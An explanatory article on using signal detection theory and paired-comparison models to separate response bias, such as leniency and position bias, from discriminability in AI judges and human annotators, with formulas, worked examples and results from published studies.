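# Separating response bias from discriminability in AI judges and human annotators

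## What is the difference between a judge's bias and its ability to tell good answers from bad?

In AI research, a judge is a person or a language model that grades an answer or chooses between answers. The answer may be an essay, a solution to a math problem, or the record of a software agent's attempt to fill in a spreadsheet. Human judges, called annotators, used to do most of this work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of it because people are slow and expensive. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed roughly 800 hours of human work to reliably label 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers. The most accurate AI judge they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the same recordings for about $100.

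In pointwise scoring, a judge looks at one answer and gives it a score or a plain accept or reject. In pairwise ranking, it looks at two answers to the same question and picks the better one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences, while pointwise verdicts matter most when someone needs an absolute grade, as in marking a student's work against a rubric.

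Developers use judges' verdicts to compare models and to train them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) mentions both uses for pairwise judging and calls the second "learning from AI feedback", in which one model learns from another's preferences. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training a model against a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training it against a pointwise one on the same hardware. Some judges monitor other models instead of grading them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a model-based reviewer as one layer of the company's internal monitoring.

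Response bias is a tendency towards one response whatever the content of the answers. The two forms that matter most for what follows are position bias and leniency. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines position bias as favouring a particular position "regardless of content". A judge with this bias might favour an answer because it comes first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with an early description of biases in AI judges, in 2023. Leniency is a tendency to accept answers, or to score them highly, whatever their quality. Sun and colleagues ran 27 AI judges over their recordings and found three times as many wrong acceptances as wrong rejections. A little of that difference arose because the set held 57 failures for every 43 successes.

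*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied its consistency tests for AI judges to human evaluators and found that the humans also contradicted themselves, especially on complex tasks.

Bias is different from an inability to judge. A teacher who passes nearly everyone may still know which essays are weak, while another may pass the right number of students without knowing which ones deserve it. Nobody can know from a list of passes and fails alone whether a teacher can tell strong essays from weak ones.

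### Evidence and criterion

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Their solution is signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. It was first applied to perception, for example to tell whether a listener had heard a faint tone or only said so. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later applications in lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In all of these, as in grading answers, someone has to decide which of two kinds each item is.

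On this theory, a judge who reads an answer registers the evidence in its favour as a single number on an internal scale. For a juror, that number might be how guilty the defendant seems. Good answers produce more evidence than bad ones on average, but the amount varies because some good answers look clumsy, some bad ones look polished, and the judge's attention wanders. The evidence from good answers therefore forms one bell curve, and the evidence from bad answers forms another that sits lower on the scale and overlaps the first.

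The theory assumes that the judge then uses a simple rule to turn evidence into a verdict. It accepts an answer if the evidence exceeds a fixed amount, called the criterion, and rejects it otherwise. The hit rate, H, is the share of good answers whose evidence exceeds the criterion, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad answers whose evidence exceeds it.

Lowering the criterion makes the judge accept more good answers but also more bad ones, and raising it reduces both rates. Moving the criterion therefore can't raise H while lowering F. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, only less overlap between the two curves can do that. The overlap and the criterion's position are thus separate properties of a judge, and H and F together are enough to calculate both.

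The recovery uses a function called z, which converts a share into a distance. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Take a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Since 40% of the bad curve lies above the criterion, the criterion must sit a little above the middle of that curve, by 0.25 standard deviations. Since 90% of the good curve lies above it, the criterion must sit well below the middle of the good curve, by 1.28. Add the two distances and the centres of the curves are 1.53 standard deviations apart. That distance is the judge's discriminability, d′ (read "d-prime"):

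d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell good answers from bad at all. The place of the criterion, c, comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The bias measure c is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the two curves. At c = 0 the judge favours neither response. If c is negative the judge is lenient, and if c is positive it is strict.

Both formulas assume that the curves are normal and equally wide. If the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat as the criterion moves. The formulas do not assume that a language model has impressions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping "functional, not literal" because the theory is used to separate performance into components, much as it is for medical tests, and makes no claim about how the model works inside.

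The formulas require trusted labels for which answers are good, either from a checkable result or from expert consensus. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each recording independently, and sent every split decision to two senior reviewers, who settled it by discussion. Wrong labels make a judge look worse at telling good answers from bad than it is. Suppose that one in ten of the answers labelled good is really bad, and one in ten of those labelled bad is really good. The judge above would then appear to accept 85% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, and its apparent d′ would drop from 1.53 to 1.16.

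If a judge accepts every good answer, its hit rate is 1, and if it rejects every bad one, its false-alarm rate is 0. In either case z is infinite, so d′ has no usable value. One open-weight model in the *OSReward* tests, for example, accepted every successful run in a set of hard cases, along with 92% of the failed ones. The log-linear correction avoids the problem by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of good answers and to the number of bad ones, before working out the rates. A judge that accepts 20 good answers out of 20 then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976, and a z of 1.98. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this correction recommend applying it to all data. They also describe a more common remedy that adjusts only the extreme rates, but it gives biased estimates of discriminability.

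The correction adds no information to the data, so when a judge gets a perfect score on a small test, d′ depends heavily on the size of the test. If the judge had accepted 200 good answers out of 200, the corrected z would have been 2.81.

### Two judges with the same ability

We can compare the judge from the last few paragraphs, judge A, with a stricter judge B, which accepts 60% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

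| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Bad answers accepted (F) | 40% | 10% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy, half the answers good | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, nine in ten good | 87% | 63% |
| Accuracy, one in ten good | 63% | 87% |

The two judges separate good answers from bad equally well and differ only in how much evidence they require before accepting one. When half the answers are good, their accuracy is the same, which happens to match their equal ability. When nine in ten are good, judge A's accuracy is 24 points higher than judge B's, and when only one in ten is good, it is 24 points lower. A researcher who tested both on a strong model's output would therefore call A the better judge, while one who used a weak model's output would call B better.

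Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on good answers and the accuracy on bad ones, removes the effect of the mix of good and bad answers but not the effect of the criterion. Both judges score 75% on it, but a judge with the same d′ would score 78% with its criterion at the midpoint and 62% with a very lenient one (c = −1.43). Stanislaw and Todorov make the same criticism of the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale.

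When nine answers in ten are good, that very lenient criterion gives this judge its highest possible accuracy, 91%, compared with 90% for accepting every answer unread. So c = 0 marks a neutral criterion, which isn't necessarily the best one. The best criterion depends on how common good answers are and how serious each kind of mistake is, which is why criminal trials with severe penalties require more evidence than civil cases do.

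Raw agreement between judges is no more reliable than accuracy as a measure of how well they tell good answers from bad. Two judges that accept 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree on more than 90% of answers, even though each has a d′ of zero. Agreement also depends on the share of good answers. Two judges with judge A's rates, making their mistakes independently, would agree on 67% of answers when half are good and on 79% when 90% are good.

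A graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis shows bias and discriminability separately. As a judge's criterion loosens from rejecting everything to accepting everything, its point on the graph moves from the bottom left corner to the top right along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Judges A and B are two points on the same curve. A judge with higher discriminability has a different curve, which bows further towards the top left. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen good answer gives the judge more evidence than a randomly chosen bad one. It is 0.5 for a judge with no ability, 1 for a perfect judge, and 0.86 for A and B.

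Researchers can trace the curve if the judge gives graded ratings, because each boundary between grades acts as a separate criterion, so four grades give three points. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives one point, which isn't enough to tell whether the two bell curves are equally wide.

### What accuracy misses in practice

The same thing happens with real judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges to check 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images. They then showed the judges the same answers with a plausible explanation attached. When the explanation was step-by-step reasoning, the judges rejected 29% of the wrong answers on average, down from 42%. Accuracy fell only from 58% to a little under 57%, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. In signal detection terms, c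 shifted by −0.45 towards acceptance, and d′ showed no clear change on average.

Accuracy stayed fairly stable largely because the mix of right and wrong answers was nearly even. If nine in ten answers had been wrong, the same average rates would have lowered accuracy from 46% to 35%, a drop that would have been easy to notice.

The hard cases in *OSReward* are a harsher example. They are 284 recordings, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed, and 70% of them are failures. Sun and colleagues published the rates at which each judge accepted successes and caught failures, and the formulas above turn these into d′ and c:

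| Judge, on the hard cases | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 55% | 59% | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 35% | 58% | 0.20 | +0.28 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0 | none |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 are about equally accurate, and both are well behind Claude Opus 4.8, but the rates show that the two have different problems. Sonnet separates successes from failures about as well as Opus does, and its problem is that it accepts far too often for a set made up mostly of failures. GPT-5 hardly separates them at all. Sun and colleagues call raw accuracy a trap on this set, pointing out that the best judge in the test is no more accurate than a rule that rejects everything.

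These d′ values are rough. Fewer than 90 of the hard cases are successes, so each value for the three models carries a standard error of around 0.2, and every judge contributes only one point to its curve, which leaves the assumption of equal widths untested. The gap between Sonnet and Opus is well within that error. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 is several times larger than it. (On the full set of 1,019 recordings GPT-5 does much better, with a d′ of about 2.3 against Sonnet's 2.8, so its trouble is with the hard cases in particular.)

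The distinction matters because bias and poor discrimination need different remedies. In the mid-twentieth century, radiologists discovered that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. The remedy was to go through all the images with a lenient criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. Factory inspectors tend to find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually reflects a drift in the criterion, and the remedies that work would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see the faults.

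Cacioli makes the equivalent point about language models. A model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better design, while one that discriminates well but reports its confidence badly only needs recalibrating. There is evidence that prompts can shift a model's criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) varied prompts in ways meant to change response bias. In the 14 comparisons where the models' responses were not already at an extreme, the criterion moved reliably every time, and d′ moved reliably in three.

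The equal-width model predicts that moving Sonnet's criterion on the hard cases to the midpoint, without changing its d′, would raise its accuracy from 59% to about 73%. Nobody has tested this prediction on these recordings. A judge that returns only a verdict gives users no score on which to set a new cut-off, so they would have to find a prompt that moves the criterion. The same move would give GPT-5 an accuracy of about 54%, slightly below its current accuracy. GPT-5 could reach 70% by rejecting nearly every run, but its verdicts would then be useless for identifying which runs had succeeded. Doing better than 70% on these recordings would require giving GPT-5 more evidence than the last five screenshots and the agent's own account of its actions, or replacing it with a better judge.

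## How are the two separated when a judge compares two answers?

Judge A, the lenient grader, and judge B, the strict one, have the same discriminability, a d′ of 1.53. When each judge has to choose the better of two answers, one good and one bad, signal detection theory predicts that both will choose the good one 86% of the time. Neither has to decide whether an answer is good enough, so A's leniency and B's strictness don't affect the result.

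Psychologists call a comparison a forced choice when the judge must pick one item and cannot declare a tie. In the textbook view, given by Stanislaw and Todorov, a forced choice involves no criterion, so the share of correct choices measures discriminability alone, provided that the judge doesn't favour any alternative in advance. That condition often fails. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, notes that researchers often describe the task as "bias-free" because nobody can lean towards "yes" when "yes" isn't an option, but participants can still lean towards the second of two presentations. A judge of written answers can likewise have a position bias.

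### The difference between two evaluations

To measure that bias, suppose the judge gets one number from each answer, as in single-answer grading, and subtracts the second number from the first. The difference averages d′ when the first answer is better and −d′ when the second is better. The noise in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 1. If the two evaluations are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

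This again gives two bell curves, one for pairs whose first answer is better and one for pairs whose second answer is better. The judge answers "first" whenever the difference exceeds a criterion, k. For an unbiased judge, k is zero. A judge that favours the first slot has a negative k, so it answers "first" even when the second answer gave somewhat more evidence.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate need new definitions here. H is the rate of answering "first" when the first answer is better, and F is the rate of answering "first" when the second is better. Under the model,

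z(H) = (d′ − k)/√2 and z(F) = (−d′ − k)/√2

Subtracting one equation from the other removes k, and adding them removes d′. That leaves

d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The second formula is the same as for single answers, but c now measures position bias instead of leniency. Here c equals k/√2, the criterion in standard deviations of the difference. A negative c means a bias towards the first slot, and a positive c means a bias towards the second.

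Dividing by √2 puts d′ on the same scale as in single-answer grading, but some researchers skip this step. *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, which tested how well people compare musical intervals, defined hits and false alarms by slot in this way but reported z(H) − z(F) as d′. Omitting the division makes d′ 41% higher for the same performance, so readers have to check the formula before comparing d′ across studies.

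### What position bias does to accuracy

A judge with H = 0.95 and F = 0.50 nearly always picks the better answer when it comes first, but only half the time when it comes second. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is 1.645/√2, or 1.16, and c is −0.82.

If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, the judge is right 95% of the time on one half and 50% on the other, or 72.5% overall. A judge with the same d′ and no position bias would be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 79.5%, where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. The bias therefore lowers accuracy by seven points without changing how well the judge tells the answers apart.

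The judges in the table all have this d′ of 1.16. The last column gives the d′ that a researcher would infer from accuracy alone by assuming the judge had no bias.

| Criterion (c) | H | F | Accuracy, order balanced | d′ inferred from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 79.5% | 1.16 |
| −0.82 (favours first) | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.85 |
| +0.82 (favours second) | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 0.85 |
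| −1.50 (strongly favours first) | 99% | 75% | 62% | 0.43 |

Balancing the order removes the effect of the bias's direction. The second and third judges lean opposite ways but get the same accuracy, and neither favors a model whose answers appear equally often in each slot. Without balance, accuracy depends heavily on how often the better answer comes first. The second judge would score 86% if the better answer came first in 80% of pairs, and 59% if it came first in 20%. A researcher who always put the better answer first would see 95% and, assuming no bias, infer a d′ of 2.33, twice the true value.

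But balancing doesn't restore the lost accuracy. The stronger the lean, the closer the balanced score gets to 50%, so a judge with good discriminability can look like a poor one. When a developer compares two models, the lean also shrinks the measured gap between them, though the better model still scores higher.

The loss can also cancel the advantage of comparing answers over grading them. With a d′ of 1.16 and a neutral criterion, a judge that grades answers one at a time gets 72% of them right when half are good. Pairwise comparison should raise that to 79.5%, because the judge has two pieces of evidence for each decision. The judge in the example gets only 72.5% right because its preference for the first slot removes nearly all of that gain.

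### The same separation in log-odds

Much of the work on AI judges uses a different scale. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an even chance has log-odds of 0 and a 95% chance has log-odds of 2.94. In this version the judge picks a given answer with log-odds

Δ + b when the answer comes first, and Δ − b when it comes second.

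The judge compares answers A and B in both orders, which gives two log-odds of choosing A, one with A first and one with A second. Half their sum is the preference difference, Δ, which is how much the judge favours A over B once position is removed. Half their difference, taken as A first minus A second, is the position term, b, which is how much the first slot adds to an answer's log-odds.

Suppose that every pair is alike for the judge above. It picks the better answer 95% of the time when that answer is in the first slot (log-odds of 2.94) and 50% of the time when it is in the second (log-odds of 0). Both Δ and b are then 1.47. With b removed, the judge would pick the better answer 81% of the time. This differs slightly from 79.5% because the log-odds model uses a slightly different curve from the bell curve of signal detection theory. A lean towards the first slot makes b positive but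 c negative.

Both versions descend from older models of comparison. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes a family in which every item has a score and the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses a normal curve to convert that difference into a probability. It assumes that each item produces a noisy impression and the stronger impression wins, which is the process described above without the position bias. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead, so the log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores.

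In Cattelan's running example, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. The Thurstone model gave London a score of 0.98 and Paris 0.56, which implies a 66% chance that a student prefers London. The scores summarise the students' preferences, for which there is no correct answer.

Davidson and Beaver added order to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain the addition with two cases: a taster may prefer a sample simply because it came first, and a sports team tends to win more often at home. If the items have strengths π₁ and π₂ and the first is in the favoured place, it wins with probability

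γπ₁/(γπ₁ + π₂)

A γ of 1 means that order has no effect. In log-odds, the expression is log π₁ − log π₂ + log γ, so Δ is the difference in log strengths and b is log γ. In the worked example γ is 4.4, so being in the first slot multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 4.4.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI judges and cites Davidson and Beaver as its origin. It gives each judge its own position term and set of scores, and uses more than 410,000 judgments collected from 21 judges in both orders. Separate terms make sense because position bias varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted three judges on the same summaries and got position terms of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, all towards the second slot. Position bias is also visible without a fitted model. In *Disentangling and Mitigating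 Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs.

One observation of one pair in one order can't separate Δ from b, since a strong preference and a strong position effect would produce the same verdict. Judging the pair repeatedly in both orders separates them. A ring of comparisons can too, even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, with the answer named first always in the first slot. The three score differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. This works only if a single score per answer describes the judge's preferences. A judge that really prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X would seem to have a position bias.

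Some judges give graded verdicts, such as "A much better" or "B slightly better". *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scored these from +2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better) and applied the same sum and difference. Verdicts of "A much better" in one order and "tie" in the other give a preference of 1 and a position bias of 1. This arithmetic treats the steps of the scale as equal and becomes inaccurate near the ends of the scale. If the true preference and bias were both 1.5, the first verdict should be +3, but the scale stops at +2, so both estimates come out at 1.

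Treating b as constant is also a simplification. Butler and Whelan describe a version in which each team has its own home advantage, and some answers could likewise gain more than others from coming first. For example, a long answer might gain more if the judge loses track of whatever follows it. If each answer has its own term, b is only an average of those terms.

### Slots and labels

In most prompts, the first answer is labelled "Answer A" and the second "Answer B". A judge that favours the first slot therefore behaves identically to one that favours the letter A. Swapping the two answers does not separate these preferences, because each answer changes both its slot and its label.

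Separating them takes a second swap, in which the labels change places while the answers stay where they are. Write s for what the first slot adds to an answer's log-odds and l for what the label A adds. If the two habits simply add together, the four possible layouts give these log-odds for one of the answers:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| In the first slot | Δ + s + l | Δ + s − l |
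| In the second slot | Δ − s + l | Δ − s − l |

The ordinary swap uses only the top left and bottom right cells, so the b it measures is s + l. The other two cells measure s − l, so s and l can be separated by using all four.

A researcher who only wants fair comparisons can ignore the distinction if the labels never change, because swapping the answers reverses both habits together. The distinction matters when someone edits the prompt. A judge with a slot habit of +1 and a label habit of −1 has a b of zero in the ordinary layout, so it seems free of position bias. If a developer then replaced the letters with neutral names, the label habit would no longer cancel the slot habit, which would appear in full.

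*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used a related design for judges that choose a score from a rubric. It varied the order of the scores and tested whether a judge chose some positions more often than others. This separates a preference for a score from a preference for its position, but it doesn't measure how strongly judges favour labels when they compare two answers.

### Tests on human observers

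Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to perception, have tested these assumptions on people for decades. In a typical two-interval task, a participant sees or hears two brief presentations, one after the other, and says which contained a signal. *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* (Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, 2008) examined four common claims about this task. Two were that the task is free of bias and that its structure doesn't affect people's sensitivity. The other two concerned the difference model's prediction that sensitivity is √2 times higher when people compare two presentations than when they answer yes or no about one.

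They re-analysed 17 earlier experiments from three laboratories, then ran their own, which compared the two-interval task with two consecutive yes-or-no decisions using the same timing. They found little evidence for either of the first two claims, and their own experiment led them to reject both claims about the √2 advantage.

The formulas above account for the bias itself. The failure of the √2 prediction is a bigger problem, because a judge's d′ from comparisons may not equal the same judge's d′ from grading single answers, even after the division. This could plausibly happen with AI judges too. A language model usually reads both answers in one prompt, so its two evaluations may share errors, such as a misreading of the question. Shared errors cancel in the subtraction, which leaves less noise than the formula assumes and makes d′ look larger than in single-answer grading. It is safer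 to rank two judges against each other when they compare the same pairs in the same format, because dividing both d′ values by √2, or by any other constant, does not change their order.

People may also detect a signal better in one interval than in the other, according to Landy, and H and F alone can't distinguish this from a shifted criterion. For example, a judge with its criterion at zero might read the first answer more closely, so that a good answer stands out by 1.5 standard deviations in the first slot but only 0.8 in the second. Its H would be 86% and its F 29%, giving a c of −0.25, an apparent lean towards the first slot. Pairs without a signal can help distinguish the two explanations. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* defines a neutral criterion as one that makes an observer equally likely to choose either interval when neither contains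 a signal. For a judge comparing answers, the closest equivalent is a pair of equally bad answers.

A judge's bias can also change from one trial to the next. In data from *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, participants seemed almost unbiased overall, with a c of 0.03. But after correctly choosing the second interval, they leaned towards the second again (c = 0.25), and after correctly choosing the first, they leaned towards the first (c = −0.19). After a mistake, they tended to switch. Pooling trials with different biases can hide the bias and lower the measured ability. If the judge with a d′ of 1.16 favoured the first slot on half of its trials and the second slot equally strongly on the rest, its pooled H and F would be 72.5% and 27.5%. The formulas would then give a c of zero and a d′ of only 0.85. Human annotators can react to previous trials, as can a model that judges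 many pairs in one conversation, but an AI judge that starts afresh with each pair has no previous trial to react to.

*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) re-analysed published data and found that order effects were strong and common. It proposed that observers are sometimes undecided and favour one interval when they guess. If so, c partly measures a guessing habit rather than a shifted criterion.

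Other researchers have kept the criterion and made bias a standard part of the model. *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (DeCarlo, 2012) extends the treatment to any number of alternatives, such as when a judge picks the best of four answers. A natural way to include bias is to add a slot-specific constant to the evidence from each slot and let the judge choose the largest total. Only differences between these constants affect the choice, so four slots need three bias terms. With more than two answers there is no short formula like the one for d′ above, because every comparison with the winning answer shares that answer's noise. DeCarlo instead estimates the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed choices most probable, and by Bayesian methods.

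### Which answer is better?

As with single answers, calculating H and F requires trusted labels, in this case for which answer in each pair is better.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) took human preferences as the truth. On the site Chatbot Arena, people choose between the answers of two chatbots, and the paper used comparisons in which one answer came from the model Alpaca-13B. It measured how often AI judges agreed with people when people preferred Alpaca's answer, and how often they agreed when people preferred the other one. A d′ calculated from these rates would measure how well a judge recovers human preferences, including any human liking for polish over accuracy. Because a hit here is a vote for Alpaca rather than for the first slot, the criterion c would measure a bias for or against Alpaca's answers.

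Even with perfect labels, a single d′ depends on which pairs are in the test. Without position bias, a judge with a d′ of 0.5 on close pairs and 2.5 on easy ones would get 80% right on an even mix, for an overall d′ of about 1.2. A test with more easy pairs would give the same judge a higher d′. A fair comparison therefore requires testing both judges on the same pairs, and it helps to report d′ separately for close and easy pairs.

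The log-odds model needs no trusted labels, because Δ and b describe only what the judge prefers. That makes it much cheaper to use, but Δ cannot replace d′. Swapping the order of the answers removes biases tied to position, but a preference for long answers follows the answer to its new position and stays in Δ. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) fitted a position term and features such as elaboration jointly with quality. Across fifteen judges, it found that the preference for longer answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have a large Δ on every pair and a b of zero. If length were unrelated to quality in those pairs, its d′ would also be zero.

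## How strongly does answer order sway AI judges?

To measure the effect of order, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same slot both times, and so names a different winner, that is an order flip. The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. Published rates for AI judges range from under 20% to nearly 80%. Some of that range comes from differences in position bias, but judges also flip because they are inconsistent, and they flip more often when the two answers are close in quality.

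### What the measures capture

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 AI judges on answers that about 40 models gave to 22 tasks. It used three measures.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. In a forced choice it equals one minus the flip rate, so it also mixes noise with bias, since either one makes a judge less consistent.

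Repetition stability measures noise alone. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt in a sample three times without changing the order and took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. A judge that chose between two options by tossing a coin would average 0.75, because at least two of its three verdicts must match. The rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree is easier to interpret, and in this design it is twice the difference between the stability and 1. A stability of 0.95 therefore means that identical runs disagree 10% of the time.

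Preference fairness measures which position a judge favours, from −1 for a judge that always picks the earlier answer to +1 for one that always picks the later. For forced choices, the published formula reduces to the share of pairs where the judge picks the answer shown second in both orders, minus the share where it picks the answer shown first in both. Noise produces both kinds of pair equally often, so on average it cancels out.

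Opposite biases also cancel out. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) had models compare pairs of résumés and found that Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak. GPT-4o-mini made the same switch, but at a higher level of quality. A test with the right mix of strong and weak pairs could give either judge a fairness score near zero.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, flip rates on MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which the judges had to pick a winner, ranged from 18% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The direction of the bias depended on both the judge and the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fairness score was 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on DevBench, which is a clear lean towards the later answer. GPT-4's score went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean towards the earlier one. The length of the questions and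 answers made little difference. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are mostly of historical interest.

### How many flips can noise explain?

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, worked out how often a judge would flip if order had no effect on it. Suppose the judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently. It flips if it picks the preferred answer in the first order and the other answer in the second, or the reverse. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the flip rate is

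2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, this flip rate is 18%. It peaks at one half when p = 0.5, and averaging over pairs with different values of p can't raise it above that. A flip rate reliably above one half is therefore evidence of systematic order dependence.

The researchers then collected 9,312 verdicts from four open-weight judges on answers to 194 prompts, with every pair judged in both orders. Overall, 55.4% of pairs flipped. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. Gemma is far over the limit, but Yi is only a little more than two standard errors over it, and that estimate doesn't account for many pairs sharing a prompt. Llama and Qwen are under the limit, so the comparison is inconclusive for them.

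Awuni and colleagues also considered the opposite extreme, a judge that ignores the answers and picks the first slot with probability q. It flips at a rate of q² + (1 − q)², so Gemma's 78.8% would correspond to a q of about 0.88. This model overstates the effect of order for the panel as a whole. The four judges picked the first slot 77.8% of the time, so if they had ignored the answers, at least 65% of pairs would have flipped. Fewer did, so the content of the answers must have influenced some of the verdicts.

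Most judges lie somewhere between the two extremes, and the log-odds model from the previous section covers the cases in between. Here is the flip rate it predicts for a single pair, given the preference difference Δ and the position term b:

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 (no position bias) | 50% | 39% | 21% | 9% |
| b = 1 | 61% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| b = 2 | 79% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

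The flip rate exceeds one half only when the position term is larger than the preference difference. Below one half, very different judges can have the same flip rate. A rate of 39% could come from an unbiased judge comparing fairly close answers, or from a strongly biased judge comparing answers that are further apart. For the same reason, flip rates from different sets of answers aren't comparable. A judge with b = 1 would flip on 61% of evenly matched pairs and 13% of lopsided ones.

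To interpret a rate below one half, it helps to know how often the winner changes when the same prompt is run again. If order had no effect, swapping the answers would change the winner about as often. The table compares the two rates for seven judges. The MT-Bench figures come from Shi and colleagues, with the repeat rates converted from repetition stability. The others come from *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, which ran each prompt three times on 50 news articles.

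| Judge | Material | Identical runs disagree | Swapped orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | about 0% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MT-Bench | 22% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 2% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries | 4% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries | 13% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries | 15% | 21–26% |

Every judge changes its verdict more often when the answer order is swapped than when the same order is rerun, though none flips as much as half the time. The difference is small for GPT-OSS-120b, where noise could account for more than half of the flips. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5-mini, the two reasoning models among the summary judges, are also the noisiest, and their verdicts vary from run to run even at the settings meant to minimise randomness.

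The comparison can't distinguish a judge that favours one slot from one that gives the same verdict on identical prompts but changes it haphazardly when anything in the prompt changes, including the order. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on only 2% of repeats, but when the prompt was reworded slightly to add a tie option, it reversed 24% of the verdicts in which it named a winner both times. Haphazard flips should split evenly between the slots. On the full set of articles, GPT-4o-mini flipped towards the second slot on 36% of pairs and towards the first on 10%, so haphazard flips alone can't explain the result.

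Studies also use "flip" to mean different things. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses it for a verdict that changes when the identical prompt is rerun, with the answers in the same order. It found that judges differed roughly fortyfold in this kind of stability.

### Layout and closeness

The summary study also tested whether the layout of the prompt matters. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with each summary held to about a tenth of the article's length. Each judge then saw the article either before or after the two summaries. The table gives the share of pairs that flipped towards each slot when the judge had to pick a winner.

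| Judge | Article first: to first slot | Article first: to second slot | Article last: to first slot | Article last: to second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
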